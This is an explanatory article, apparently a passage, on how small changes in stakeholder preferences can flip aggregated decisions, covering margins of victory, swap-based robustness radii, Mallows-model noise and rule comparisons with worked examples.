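# Knife-edge decisions in preference aggregation: measuring how small changes in stakeholder input flip the outcome

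## What preference aggregation is, and when a decision counts as knife-edge

Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into a single decision. Elections are the best-known case, but a committee hiring a candidate and friends choosing a restaurant face the same problem on a smaller scale. The field that studies it is called social choice theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts, the field began in the eighteenth century with two Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the twentieth.

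A collective decision is, loosely speaking, knife-edge if it would reverse when one person's preferences shifted slightly. Other decisions would stay the same even if many of the people involved changed their minds. The difference matters because recorded preferences only approximate what people want. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, list some of the reasons: voters fill in ballots in a rush or without enough information, some cannot take part, and technical errors corrupt the record. If a result is close enough for such problems to matter, the organisers can recount, audit, collect more votes or go on discussing the issue.

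Software now does some of this combining. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors with one another, and an algorithm decides who should receive which kidney. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare eight simplified types of patient. They turned the answers into a weight for each type, and the algorithm used the weights to choose between matchings that help the same number of patients. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) point out that this method involves no vote, so any pooling of opinion happens in the fitted weights. Their own system does use a voting rule. It learns a model of each person's preferences from the choices of 1.3 million visitors to a website about unavoidable car accidents, merges the models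 into one, and applies the rule to the merged model whenever a new dilemma comes up.

Another setting is participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how a public body spends part of its money. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it, along with online deliberation platforms, among the uses that depend on the aggregate being faithful to the inputs. A third setting is an assistant built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that serves several people at once. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of an assistant that helps a family plan a holiday. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) formalises a setting of this kind, giving each user a utility function and an externally fixed priority weight. However, its tests measure how well models obey explicit policies about whose request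 comes first, and it leaves general preference aggregation to later work.

### Profiles and aggregation rules

A stakeholder is a person or group whose preferences are an input to the decision. Those preferences can take the form of a ranking of the options, a rating for each one, or a list of the options the stakeholder approves of. The full set of stakeholders' preferences in one case is a profile. The example below will recur throughout. Five stakeholders, S1 to S5, rate three options on a scale from 0 to 10:

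| Stakeholder | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| S2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| S3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| S4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| S5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Sum | 31 | 30 | 24 |

If the option with the largest sum wins, A wins. The gap, or the difference in aggregate score between the winner and the runner-up, is one point.

Adding up the columns is one aggregation rule among many. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns a decision to every possible profile. Three people who vote between two options can produce eight profiles. If each profile may lead to the first option, the second or a tie, there are 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, possible rules. Most of them are absurd, but a profile alone does not determine which rule to use.

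Seven rules will matter in what follows. The first five work on rankings and the last two on ratings.

- Plurality: each stakeholder names a favourite, and the option with the most namings wins.
- Borda: with m options, a stakeholder's first choice earns m − 1 points, the second m − 2 and so on down to 0 for the last, and the highest total wins.
- Pairwise majority: an option wins if, against each rival taken singly, more stakeholders prefer it than prefer the rival.
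- Copeland: an option gains a point for every rival it beats in these one-on-one contests and loses a point for every rival that beats it, and the highest score wins.
- Single transferable vote (STV): the option with the fewest first places drops out, its ballots pass to the next remaining choice on each, and this repeats until one option has a majority.
- Sum of ratings: the option with the largest total rating wins.
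- Maximin: each option's score is the lowest rating that any stakeholder gives it, and the highest score wins.

Pairwise majority can fail to produce a winner. If a third of a group prefers x to y to z, another third y to z to x, and the last third z to x to y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one. Copeland's method always yields at least one top scorer, but in this cycle all three options tie.

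The two rules for ratings are standard in research on group recommendation, which studies how to suggest one film or restaurant to several people, and where the sum of ratings is called Additive Utilitarian and maximin is called Least Misery. If r_i(a) is the rating that stakeholder i gives to option a, the sum of ratings selects the option with the largest Σ r_i(a), and maximin selects the option with the largest min r_i(a) (Du, 2026, *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*). Maximin protects whoever would be unhappiest, and in the example it would pick B, which nobody rates below 5. The sum of ratings only makes sense if a 7 from S3 means roughly the same as a 7 from S4, an assumption Du lists among the study's limitations.

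### Perturbations, flips and the definition

A perturbation is a change of a stated kind and size to a profile. For example, one stakeholder might change a rating by one point, replace a whole ballot, or leave the group. For rankings, the usual unit is the swap, which exchanges two neighbouring options in one stakeholder's ranking. A decision flips if a perturbation changes the chosen option.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice, fifteen people rank four options, x, y, z and w, and z beats x under Borda by 52 points to 51. (The entry awards 4 points for first place down to 1 for last. Scoring from 3 down to 0 would lower every total equally and leave the gaps unchanged.) One person, who ranks the options y, x, z, w, then swaps her top two and her bottom two, which gives x, y, w, z. Now x beats z by 52 points to 51. She still prefers x to z,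 but they are now first and last in her ranking instead of next to each other.

A decision is knife-edge under a stated rule if some perturbation no larger than a stated size can flip it. The classification depends on the rule, the kind of perturbation and its maximum size. Unless all three are specified, one can call the same decision either knife-edge or stable.

Whether a small change in input flips a decision depends partly on the aggregation rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example in which five voters grade three candidates, A, B and C, from 0 to 4. Candidate A has the highest average grade, 2.6 against 2.4 for C. If one voter lowers her grade for A from 2 to 1 and raises her grade for C from 3 to 4, the two averages swap and C wins. A rule that picks the highest median grade chooses B both before and after the change.

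The contrast between rules can be much sharper, even when they agree on the winner. Boehmer and colleagues consider an electorate in two camps that rank the candidates in exactly opposite orders. Suppose there are ten candidates and 100 voters, split 51 to 49. The larger camp's first choice wins under plurality, Borda, Copeland and STV. Its second choice beats everyone except the winner head to head, so if two voters in that camp swap their top two candidates, the second choice beats the winner too, 51 to 49, and wins under Copeland. Those two swaps don't change the STV result, because the second choice has only two first places and is soon eliminated, and both ballots then transfer back to the original winner. To win under STV, the smaller camp's favourite would have to rise from last place to first on two of the larger camp's ballots, which takes nine swaps on each. If the stated size of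 change is two swaps, the decision is therefore knife-edge under Copeland and stable under STV. Rules also differ on less contrived profiles. In the simulated elections of *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020), Borda winners usually withstood more random swaps than plurality winners did.

The kind of perturbation matters just as much. Boehmer and colleagues compare two plurality elections in which a has 50 first places and b has 49. All 50 supporters of a rank b second in one election and last in the other. In the first election, b wins if one of these supporters swaps a and b. In the second, a single swap of adjacent candidates can take a first place away from a but cannot give it to b, so it can at most produce a tie. If one voter can instead rewrite a whole ballot, either election can flip. A report that "one vote decided it" is therefore accurate for both elections but omits the difference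 in how they respond to a single swap.

Whether a decision counts as knife-edge depends on the size of the change considered. No decision flips under a change of zero, and any decision that depends on preferences flips under a large enough change. In the running example, a two-point shift by one stakeholder is enough to put B ahead under the sum of ratings, so A's win is knife-edge at two points. If flipping it took twenty points, it would be strange to call it knife-edge. The right size to test depends on how far the recorded preferences might plausibly be from the real ones, which can't be calculated from the profile and requires knowing about the stakeholders and how their answers were collected.

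### Wrong, tied and contested decisions

People often confuse the idea of a knife-edge decision with three others, most easily with that of a wrong decision. Some collective decisions have a right answer, such as whether a defendant committed the crime or whether a technology is safe. Condorcet showed that if jurors judge independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. A narrow majority is weaker evidence than this might suggest. Suppose 101 jurors, each right 60 per cent of the time, split 51 to 50, and guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand. Fifty votes on each side cancel out, leaving the evidence of one vote, so the verdict has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Such a knife-edge verdict calls for caution, but it is still more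 likely to be right than wrong. A lopsided verdict can also be wrong, because if each juror does worse than a coin toss, the majority's chance of being right falls towards zero as the jury grows.

When the inputs are preferences, there may be no such fact for the decision to match, so a "wrong" decision has to mean one that results from something like a miscounted ballot or a misapplied rule. A's one-point win in the running example has neither problem. The sums are correct, and if the five stakeholders meant their ratings, A is the right answer under the example's rule.

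An exact tie differs from a knife-edge decision, in which the rule names a winner and it takes a perturbation to change that. Had S1 given A an 8, A and B would each have totaled 30, and the sum of ratings would not have picked between them. Something outside the rule would have had to, such as a coin toss or a fixed order of the options. Noothigattu and colleagues note that no rule can always name a single winner while treating all voters alike and all options alike. Suppose there are two people and two options, one person prefers x, the other prefers y, and the rule picks x. If the two people trade ballots, the rule must still pick x, because it treats voters alike. But the trade has the same effect as exchanging the names of the options, so the rule must now pick y, because it treats options alike. Once a tie-break has settled a tie between A and B, the result is a limiting case of a knife-edge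 decision, since a single extra point for the loser is enough to reverse it.

A decision can be contested, meaning that people disagree about it, without being knife-edge. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) uses "contested" for cases in which a majority group and a minority group prefer different outcomes. A vote of 6,000 to 4,000 is contested, but flipping it would require 1,001 people to change sides, far more than any plausible number of slips or misread ballots. The 4,000 may still have a grievance. Feffer and colleagues worry about minorities that prevail in less than their share of disputes, and that worry applies just as much to decisions that are not close to flipping.

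A decision can be knife-edge without any disagreement. Suppose three people all rate one film 8, and they rate a second film 8, 8 and 7. Nobody prefers the second film, and the first wins by 24 points to 23. But if the third person had been in a slightly better mood and given the second film a 9, the first would have lost.

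## The smallest change in preferences that flips a decision

The simplest sign of a close decision is a small gap between the winner's score and the runner-up's. But the number of stakeholders needed to close a given gap depends on the voting rule. Suppose ten options compete and the winner leads by 15 points. Under plurality, each stakeholder who switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so eight must switch to flip the result. Under Borda, a stakeholder who ranks the winner first and the runner-up last gives them 9 points and 0. If she reverses her ranking, they get 0 and 9, so the runner-up gains 18 points on the winner and her change alone flips the result.

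It is therefore often more useful to measure the smallest change that flips the decision. One can count it in stakeholders, swaps, or points of error on a rating scale.

### Counting stakeholders

The margin of victory is the smallest number of voters who could change the outcome by voting differently. Xia (2012), in *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, worked out how hard this margin is to compute under a range of voting rules. Xia counts a new tie as a changed outcome, so under plurality the margin is half the vote gap between the top two candidates, rounded up. The work was motivated by election audits, in which officials in the United States often compare a random sample of electronic vote records with the paper copies. The wider the margin, the fewer ballots they have to check.

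For Borda and other rules that award points by position, the procedure compares the winner with one rival at a time. It subtracts the rival's points from the winner's on each ballot and sorts the ballots from the largest difference to the smallest. It then rewrites them in that order, putting the rival first and the winner last, until the winner no longer leads that rival. The margin is the smallest number of rewritten ballots across all rivals. This works because each ballot contributes separately to the difference between the two options, so the best ballots to rewrite are the ones that favour the winner most.

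The same method works for sums of ratings. In the running example, A beats B by 31 to 30, and S1 is one of the two stakeholders who favour A over B most, by 9 to 6. If S1 gave A a 0 and B a 10 instead, B would win by 34 to 22, so the margin is one stakeholder. The margin would still be one if A led by 12 points, because S1 can shift the difference between the sums by 13. In a group of five with a scale from 0 to 10, a margin of one is therefore weak evidence that a decision was close.

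Under maximin, one stakeholder can nearly always flip the decision. B wins the running example with a minimum rating of 5. If S3 gives B a 0 and A a 10, B's minimum drops to 0, A's becomes the 5 from S5, and A wins. In a group of any size, a single zero would make the winner lose as long as some other option had a minimum above zero.

In large electorates, one-vote margins should be rare for most rules. Xia proved this for a broad class that includes Borda, Copeland and STV, assuming that voters draw their rankings independently from one fixed distribution in which every ranking has some chance. As the number of voters n grows, the margin grows in proportion to either n or its square root. Even if each voter chooses between two options by tossing a fair coin, the typical margin is about 40 votes with 10,000 voters and about 400 with a million. If each voter instead has a 52 per cent chance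 of choosing the first option, the typical margins are 200 and 20,000. The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it does not show that one-vote margins are rare in a committee of five.

### Counting swaps

The margin of victory counts a voter who changes her ranking slightly the same as one who reverses it. The two 50-to-49 plurality elections from Boehmer and colleagues described earlier both have a margin of one, but b can win the first with a single swap. In the second, a's supporters rank b last, so with ten candidates, one supporter acting alone would need nine swaps to make b win.

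In this second contest, b could win if two of a's supporters each swapped a with whichever candidate they rank next, which would leave a with 48 first places and b with 49. Boehmer and colleagues' conclusion that b can win only if at least one voter changes her mind drastically is therefore too strong. If a single voter must make all the changes, b needs nine swaps to win this contest and one to win the first, but if several voters can share the changes, b needs only two swaps here.

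Under plurality the discrepancy can't get much bigger, because one swap is always enough to take a first place away from the leader. It can be larger under Borda, where with ten candidates, leads of one point and 17 points can both have a margin of one. A single swap reverses the one-point lead if some voter ranks the winner directly above the runner-up, but reversing the 17-point lead takes at least nine swaps, since no swap changes the gap by more than two points.

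The idea of counting swaps comes from research on bribery. *Swap Bribery* (2009) introduced the problem of making a favoured candidate win on a limited budget when each voter charges a price for every swap. In *On Elections with Robust Winners* (2013), Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind measured the reliability of a result by the smallest number of swaps that would stop the current winner from winning, which they called the robustness radius. This is destructive swap bribery with every swap priced the same, but the answer is just as informative when the swaps are honest mistakes. A tie counts as a loss for the winner, so both of the 50-to-49 elections have a radius of one.

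They argue for counting swaps because of the mistakes people tend to make. A voter who has not studied the options may put two similar ones in the wrong order, and someone filling in a ballot may exchange two neighbours, but few people rank their favourite last by accident. They don't claim swaps are always the better unit. A faulty voting machine can garble a whole ballot, and Xia's count of whole ballots suits such errors better.

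Under Borda, the radius is easy to compute by hand. A swap that lowers the winner or raises the rival cuts the winner's lead by one point, and a swap that exchanges the two cuts it by two. To use the fewest swaps, we therefore start with the ballots that rank the winner above the rival with the fewest candidates between them. Suppose the winner leads by five points and is directly above the rival on two ballots. Exchanging them on both ballots cuts the lead to one point. A third swap, on a ballot with other candidates between the two, produces a tie, and a fourth puts the rival ahead.

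For other rules that award points by position, a swap can change the scores a lot near the top of a ballot and not at all further down. Shiryaev and colleagues handle this by working out how best to divide a limited number of swaps among the ballots. For each ballot, they compute the most that one swap, two swaps and so on could help the rival. They then go through the ballots in order, recording at each one the best result so far for every possible number of swaps used. This avoids trying every possible division.

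They also asked how large the radius can get under each rule. If 100 voters all rank the same one of ten candidates first, and the two halves of the electorate rank the other nine in opposite orders, a rival needs 410 swaps to draw level under Borda. Under plurality, 50 swaps are enough. The voters in each half share a second choice, so swapping the top two candidates on that half's 50 ballots gives the second choice half the first places. No election of this size has a radius above 88 under plurality.

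This makes Borda look far more robust than plurality, but Shiryaev and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Procaccia and co-authors found the reverse. That study measured the share of random swaps that leave the result unchanged, and judged each rule by its most fragile elections instead of its most robust ones. Under plurality, a random swap usually falls below the top of a ballot and changes nobody's score, while under Borda every swap moves a point from one candidate to another. Whether Borda is more robust than plurality therefore depends on whether the errors are random or chosen to do the most damage, and on which elections are compared.

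### Errors in ratings

Ratings can be slightly wrong without changing the order of options in anyone's ranking. When ratings are summed, a short formula gives how many points of error are possible without changing the winner. Let w_i be the weight of stakeholder i and r_i(a) the rating i gives option a, so that the option's score is Σ w_i r_i(a). Suppose each of i's recorded ratings may be off by up to e_i in either direction.

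In the worst case for the winner, every stakeholder has overrated it and underrated the runner-up by the full amount. Correcting stakeholder i's ratings then lowers the winner's score by w_i e_i and raises the runner-up's by the same amount, which closes the gap by 2 w_i e_i, or 2 Σ w_i e_i over all stakeholders. If the gap is larger than this total, no combination of errors within the stated limits can flip the decision. Options further behind than the runner-up can be ignored because their gaps to the winner are even larger.

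*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound for a system in which several language models debate a multiple-choice question. Each model assigns a probability to every answer, and the system takes a weighted average of these probabilities. The derivation doesn't require the inputs to be probabilities, so it applies equally to ratings from people.

In the running example, all weights are 1 and the gap between A (31) and B (30) is one point. If all five stakeholders may be off by the same amount e on each option, the bound is 2 × 5 × e, which equals the gap when e = 0.1. An error of a tenth of a point by everyone could lower A and raise B by half a point each, producing a tie at 30.5. If only one stakeholder is unreliable, an error of half a point on each option could also produce a tie.

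The bound is cautious because it assumes that all errors shift the gap in the same direction, and because it allows errors that the scale rules out, such as raising a rating that is already 10. Only errors that favour one option over another change the gap. A rater who adds a point to everything raises A and B equally and leaves the gap unchanged.

With the same ratings, the decision is much less sensitive to error under maximin. B wins with a minimum of 5, against 2 for A and 2 for C. If everyone's ratings may be off by up to e, B's minimum can fall to 5 − e and A's can rise to 2 + e. These are equal at e = 1.5, which is fifteen times the error that produces a tie under the sum. If only one stakeholder is unreliable, their ratings would have to be off by at least 2.5 points to produce a tie. S3 could do this by raising A from 2 to 4.5 and lowering B from 7 to 4.5.

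This is because small errors add up in a sum but not in a minimum. If each stakeholder's ratings can be off by up to e, the gap between the sums can shrink by 2e per stakeholder, but the maximin gap can shrink by only 2e in total. Yet S3 can overturn B's maximin win by rewriting a few ratings from scratch, as shown above. B's win is therefore stable under imprecise ratings, but knife-edge if one stakeholder may have misunderstood the question or may want to block B.

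### When the calculation is hard

Trying every possible change would eventually find the smallest one that flips the decision, but this is practical only when there are few options. With five stakeholders and ten options, there are about 18 million ways to change one stakeholder's ranking, and a computer can check them all. With twenty options, each stakeholder has more than two quintillion possible rankings, which is too many to check.

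Some rules allow a shortcut, such as sorting the ballots under Borda. Computer scientists call a task easy if some method can complete it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard task, and finding one would also provide such methods for a vast number of other problems for which nobody has found one so far.

| Rule | Fewest voters who must change | Fewest swaps |
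|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy |
| Borda | Easy | Easy |
| Pairwise majority | Easy | Easy |
| Copeland | NP-hard | NP-hard if swaps have different prices |
| STV | NP-hard, even to tell whether one voter is enough | NP-hard if swaps have different prices |

Shiryaev and colleagues' proof for the last two rules requires some swaps to have zero weight and others positive weight, so it doesn't settle the case in which all swaps have the same weight. The smallest change is easy to compute under the two ratings rules. The sum requires only sorting, and maximin requires only comparing minimums.

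The smallest change is hard to find under Copeland because unseating the winner may require reversing several one-on-one contests at once. Each ballot helps with only some of those contests, so the value of rewriting it depends on which other ballots one rewrites. Xia shows that finding the smallest set of ballots is as hard as a puzzle already known to be hard, in which one must choose triples from a list so that they cover every item in a collection exactly once. The same proof technique works for the rule that voting theorists call maximin, which scores each option by its worst one-on-one result and is different from the lowest-rating rule used here.

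Under STV, a single ballot can change which candidate drops out first. That changes where other ballots transfer, and so can change who drops out next and who finally wins. Earlier researchers had shown that it is NP-hard for a lone voter to find a ballot that makes a given candidate win. Xia extended this result to the margin of victory by adding a candidate who wins unless one supporter switches to a ballot that solves the lone voter's problem. A fast way to tell whether the margin is one would therefore also solve that problem.

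These results concern the worst cases, and in practice the margin can often still be computed or approximated. Xia gives a fast method that overestimates the Copeland margin by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of options. For STV, Blom, Teague and colleagues, in *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, compute the exact margin by branch and bound, a search that drops a set of possibilities once it cannot beat the best answer so far. (IRV, or instant-runoff voting, is STV with one winner.) They report a substantial improvement on the best earlier method.

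Another option is to estimate the margin from a sample of the ballots. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (Dey and Narahari, 2015) shows that this can work efficiently even for Copeland. However, part of the allowed error is a fixed fraction of the electorate. If that fraction is 1 per cent and there are 10,000 voters, the estimate may be off by 100 votes or more. That is accurate enough to confirm a comfortable win, but not accurate enough to distinguish a margin of one vote from a margin of fifty.

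None of this matters for a group of five choosing among three options, because there are only 7,776 possible profiles of rankings and a computer can run any of these rules on all of them in moments.

### When the decision is a committee

Many decisions select several options at once, such as the projects that a funding agency will support. For these decisions, one can also ask how much of the result a small change would alter. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) define two measures in *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules*. The robustness radius is again the smallest number of swaps that changes the result. The robustness level is the largest number of selected options that a single swap can replace in any election.

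Among the established rules they examined, the level was always either one or the size of the whole committee. An example with three experts, four projects and money for two shows how this comes about:

| Expert | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q, R, S |
| 2 | R, P, S, Q |
| 3 | S, Q, R, P |

Under k-Borda, the k options with the highest Borda scores win. P and R have 5 points each and Q and S have 4, so the agency funds P and R. If Expert 1 swaps P and Q, then Q and R have 5 points each, and Q replaces P. A swap raises one option's score and lowers another's, so at most one funded project can lose its place.

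The Chamberlin–Courant rule is meant to give every voter at least one option she likes. One way to score a committee is to count the options each voter ranks above her favourite member and add up the counts, so the lowest total wins. Before the swap, the best pair is P and S, with a total of 1, because Experts 1 and 3 get their first choices and Expert 2 gets her second. Every other pair scores at least 2. Swapping P and Q, which are adjacent in Expert 1's ranking, replaces both chosen projects. The best pair is then Q and R, again with a total of 1, and every other pair scores at least 2.

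This happens because the rule chooses members for how well they complement one another. When Q becomes the better choice for Expert 1, it also represents Expert 3 reasonably well, which frees the other place for Expert 2's favourite. STV for committees has the same weakness. Bredereck and colleagues think such results are hard to avoid for rules that aim for diversity or proportional representation. They suggest that an agency invite more experts if it finds its radius too small. Computing that radius is easy for k-Borda but NP-hard for Chamberlin–Courant and STV.

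*Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026) extends the analysis to ballots on which voters mark the options they approve of. The smallest change to such a ballot is to add an approval, remove one, or move one to another option. If the committee consists of the most-approved options, any one of these changes replaces at most one member. Under the approval version of Chamberlin–Courant and several rules designed for proportional representation, each of these changes can replace the whole committee.

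Satisfaction approval voting gives each voter one point, split equally among the options she approves, so adding an approval can change the result more than moving one from one option to another. Suppose two places are available. One voter approves a1 and a2, which get half a point each and have no other support, while b1 and b2 have 0.4 points each from other ballots. If the voter also approves a fifth option that nobody else supports, a1 and a2 drop to a third of a point each, and b1 and b2 take both places. Moving an approval cannot replace both winners, because the number of approvals on the ballot stays the same and only two scores change. Faliszewski and colleagues find that computing the radius is easy for this rule and for plain approval counting, and NP-hard for the other five rules they study.

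### Margins and private votes

The margin of victory also limits how accurately an organiser can announce a result while keeping the ballots private. Differential privacy is a standard way of protecting individuals in published statistics. It adds randomness to the result so that changing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor, e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. When the margin is one, changing a single ballot can change the winner, so an organiser who always announced the true winner would break this guarantee.

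Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026), in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, ask how large the margin must be for a private procedure to announce the true winner with high probability. Their general method assumes a trusted organiser who sees all the ballots. The method picks the announced result at random, and the true winner is e^(ε × margin / 2) times as likely to be picked as each other possible result. With m options, the chance of a wrong announcement is at most γ once the margin reaches 2 log((m + 1)/γ)/ε + 1. For three options, ε = 1 and a 5 per cent chance of error, the required margin is ten voters, however many people vote.

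For small groups this is a severe requirement. Five people who vote unanimously under plurality have a margin of three, since three of them would have to switch for another option to win. With three options and ε = 1, the method would announce their unanimous choice only about 60 per cent of the time. (The calculation counts "no winner" as a possible announcement, as the general method does.)

If voters don't trust the organiser, each can scramble her own ballot before sending it. The errors from all the ballots then accumulate, and Hillebrand and colleagues show that the required margin grows at least roughly with the square root of the number of voters.

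The general method is also hard to use with STV, because it needs to know the margin, which is NP-hard to compute under that rule. Hillebrand and colleagues prove that no fast private procedure can match the method's accuracy unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. If one existed, anyone could estimate the margin by running it many times on the same ballots, since varying results would indicate a small margin and unchanging results a large one. They prove that obtaining this estimate is itself NP-hard.

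### Equal distance, unequal risk

All of these measures describe the most damaging change of a given size, but they don't measure how many other changes of that size would flip the result. In the plurality election where all 50 of a's supporters rank b second, any of them can make b win with one swap. If only one supporter ranks b second and the other 49 rank b last, the gap is still one point, the margin of victory is still one voter, and the smallest change that flips the result is still one swap.

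With 99 voters and ten candidates, there are 891 possible swaps of neighbouring candidates. In the first version, 50 of them make b win, and in the second only one does. If one swap happened at random, b's chance of winning would be about 5.6 per cent in the first version and 0.1 per cent in the second. Boehmer and colleagues argue that such averages are probably more relevant in practice than the worst case. Unlike a worst-case measure, such an average requires an assumption about which errors people are likely to make.

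## The chance that random error flips a decision

Suppose a university department uses the Borda count to choose a new professor, and some members later wonder whether colleagues misranked a few candidates by accident. To judge how likely such mistakes were to have changed the appointment, they need the flip probability, which is the chance that random error of a stated size changes the decision.

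### Counting profiles

*On the Robustness of Winners* defines the chance that random error flips a decision by counting the profiles exactly r swaps away from the recorded one. If all of these profiles are equally likely, the fraction in which the original winner still wins is the winner's chance of surviving r swaps, and the remaining fraction is the flip probability.

In the running example, the ratings of S1, S2 and S4 give the ranking A, B, C, those of S3 give B, C, A, and those of S5 give C, B, A. Under plurality, A wins with three first places against one each for B and C. Ten profiles are one swap away, and A wins or ties for first in all of them. Fifty profiles are two swaps away, and A wins alone in 23 of these, ties for first in 21 and loses in 6. The six losses occur when two of A's supporters both swap A with B, or when one of them does so and S5 swaps C with B. A tie for first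 counts as a win in the study's measure, so A still wins after two swaps with a probability of 88 per cent.

This soon becomes impossible for larger groups. With 100 voters and ten candidates, about 10²³ profiles are exactly ten swaps away. A short calculation gives this total, but nobody knows a fast way to count the profiles in which the original winner still wins. The study proves that this count is #P-hard even under plurality, where it is easy to find the smallest number of swaps that changes the winner. #P-hardness is the counterpart of NP-hardness for counting problems, and a fast method for any #P-hard problem would give a fast way to compute margins under Copeland and STV.

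The proof starts from a problem about pairing people from two groups, where only some pairs are allowed. The task is to count the ways to choose k allowed pairs so that nobody appears twice. The proof converts any such problem into an election in which one candidate has k too many first places and another has k too few. A third candidate can win after 3k swaps only if the surplus moves from the candidate with too many to the one with too few through k allowed pairs, with three swaps per pair. So the number of profiles in which the third candidate wins equals the number of ways to choose the pairs.

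With approval ballots, the difficulty of computing the chance of a flip depends on the voting rule. Faliszewski and colleagues ask what fraction of the ways to add or remove a given number of approvals would leave the chosen committee unchanged. If the most-approved options win, a fast method computes this fraction exactly. Under satisfaction approval voting, where an extra approval also reduces the points of the other options on the ballot, computing it is #P-hard.

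### Sampling with the Mallows model

An estimate is much easier to get than an exact count. One can draw random profiles at the chosen distance r and record how often the original winner still wins. Making r random swaps in a row can produce a profile that is too close to the original, because a later swap can undo an earlier one. *On the Robustness of Winners* therefore counts the ways to divide r swaps among the ballots and draws from these in the right proportions. This takes a long time with more than 20 candidates.

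In their 2022 study of election winners, Boehmer and colleagues avoided the problem by using the Mallows model, a standard model of noise in rankings. Baumeister and Hogrebe, in *Complexity of Election Evaluation and Probabilistic Robustness*, had earlier examined noisy elections from a computational point of view. If a stakeholder recorded the ranking v, the model replaces it with the ranking v′ with probability

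P(v′) = φ^κ(v, v′) / Z

where κ(v, v′) is the smallest number of swaps that turns v into v′, and φ is a dispersion parameter between 0 and 1. The constant Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)…(1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)), for m options, makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each further swap multiplies the probability by φ. With three options and φ = 0.1, a stakeholder keeps the recorded ranking with a probability of 82 per cent. Each of the two rankings one swap away has a probability of 8 per cent, each of the two rankings two swaps away has 0.8 per cent, and the full reversal has less than 0.1 per cent. At φ = 0 nothing changes, and at φ = 1 every ranking is equally likely.

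For a fixed φ, noise gets weaker relative to a completely random ranking as the number of options grows. At φ = 0.5 with three options, the expected number of swaps is 60 per cent of the number expected in a completely random ranking. This falls to 32 per cent with ten options and 4 per cent with a hundred. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, warn that many experiments have kept φ fixed while varying the number of options. In a robustness test, this could make a winner seem more robust only because the noise is weaker.

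The normalised dispersion parameter, norm-φ, removes this problem. *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (2021) introduced it under the name rel-φ. The user sets norm-φ between 0 and 1, and the computer finds the φ for which the expected number of swaps per ballot is

norm-φ × m(m − 1)/4

With m options, a completely random ranking is on average m(m − 1)/4 swaps away from any given ranking. Norm-φ is the expected number of swaps per ballot divided by that average. With ten options, norm-φ = 0.1 means an average of 2.25 swaps per ballot.

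To estimate a flip probability, Boehmer and colleagues replace every ballot with a random draw from the Mallows model centred on that ballot, apply the voting rule to the new profile, and note who wins. They repeat this 500 times at each noise level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With 500 repetitions, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most about 2.2 percentage points. When they reran some of the experiments with 4,000 repetitions per level, the results barely changed.

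They summarise each election by its 50%-winner threshold, the smallest tested noise level (norm-φ) at which the original winner's chance of winning falls below 50 per cent. The threshold makes elections easy to compare, but it measures only how much noise makes the winner lose about half the time. An organiser worried about a 5 per cent chance of error needs the winner's probability of winning at low noise, which can differ between two elections with the same threshold.

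### Noise in ratings

For sums of ratings, no sampling is necessary if the errors are normally distributed. In the running example, A leads B by 31 to 30. Suppose each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between the two sums then contains ten such errors, five for A and five for B. Their variances add up to 10, so the standard deviation of the difference is √10, or about 3.16. B overtakes A if the errors shift the difference by more than one point in B's favour, which is 0.32 standard deviations. That happens about 38 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation of each error is half a point, the figure is about 26 per cent. (C, seven points behind A, overtakes it only about 1 per cent of the time even with the larger errors.)

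In general, with n stakeholders and errors of standard deviation s, the chance that the runner-up overtakes the winner is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −gap / (s√(2n)). This calculation adds noise to the recorded ratings. If the recorded ratings already contain errors of this size, and nothing else is known about what the five people think, the chance that B is really ahead is also 38 per cent. The chance that asking the five people again would put B ahead is slightly higher, about 41 per cent, because the new answers would contain errors too.

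Under maximin, which picks B, errors with a standard deviation of 1 put A ahead of B only about 2 per cent of the time.

Group size affects the chance of a random flip more than it affects the worst case. Suppose 500 stakeholders give A an average lead of 0.2 points, the same as in the group of five. An error of a tenth of a point by everyone, in the most damaging direction, still produces a tie. But the total gap is 100 points, and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 give it a standard deviation of only 31.6, so the flip probability falls from 38 per cent to 0.08 per cent.

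### Which rules withstand noise

Boehmer and colleagues compared the plurality, Borda, Copeland, STV and Bucklin rules. Bucklin counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until some option has a majority. If several reach a majority at the same stage, the one with the most support at that stage wins.

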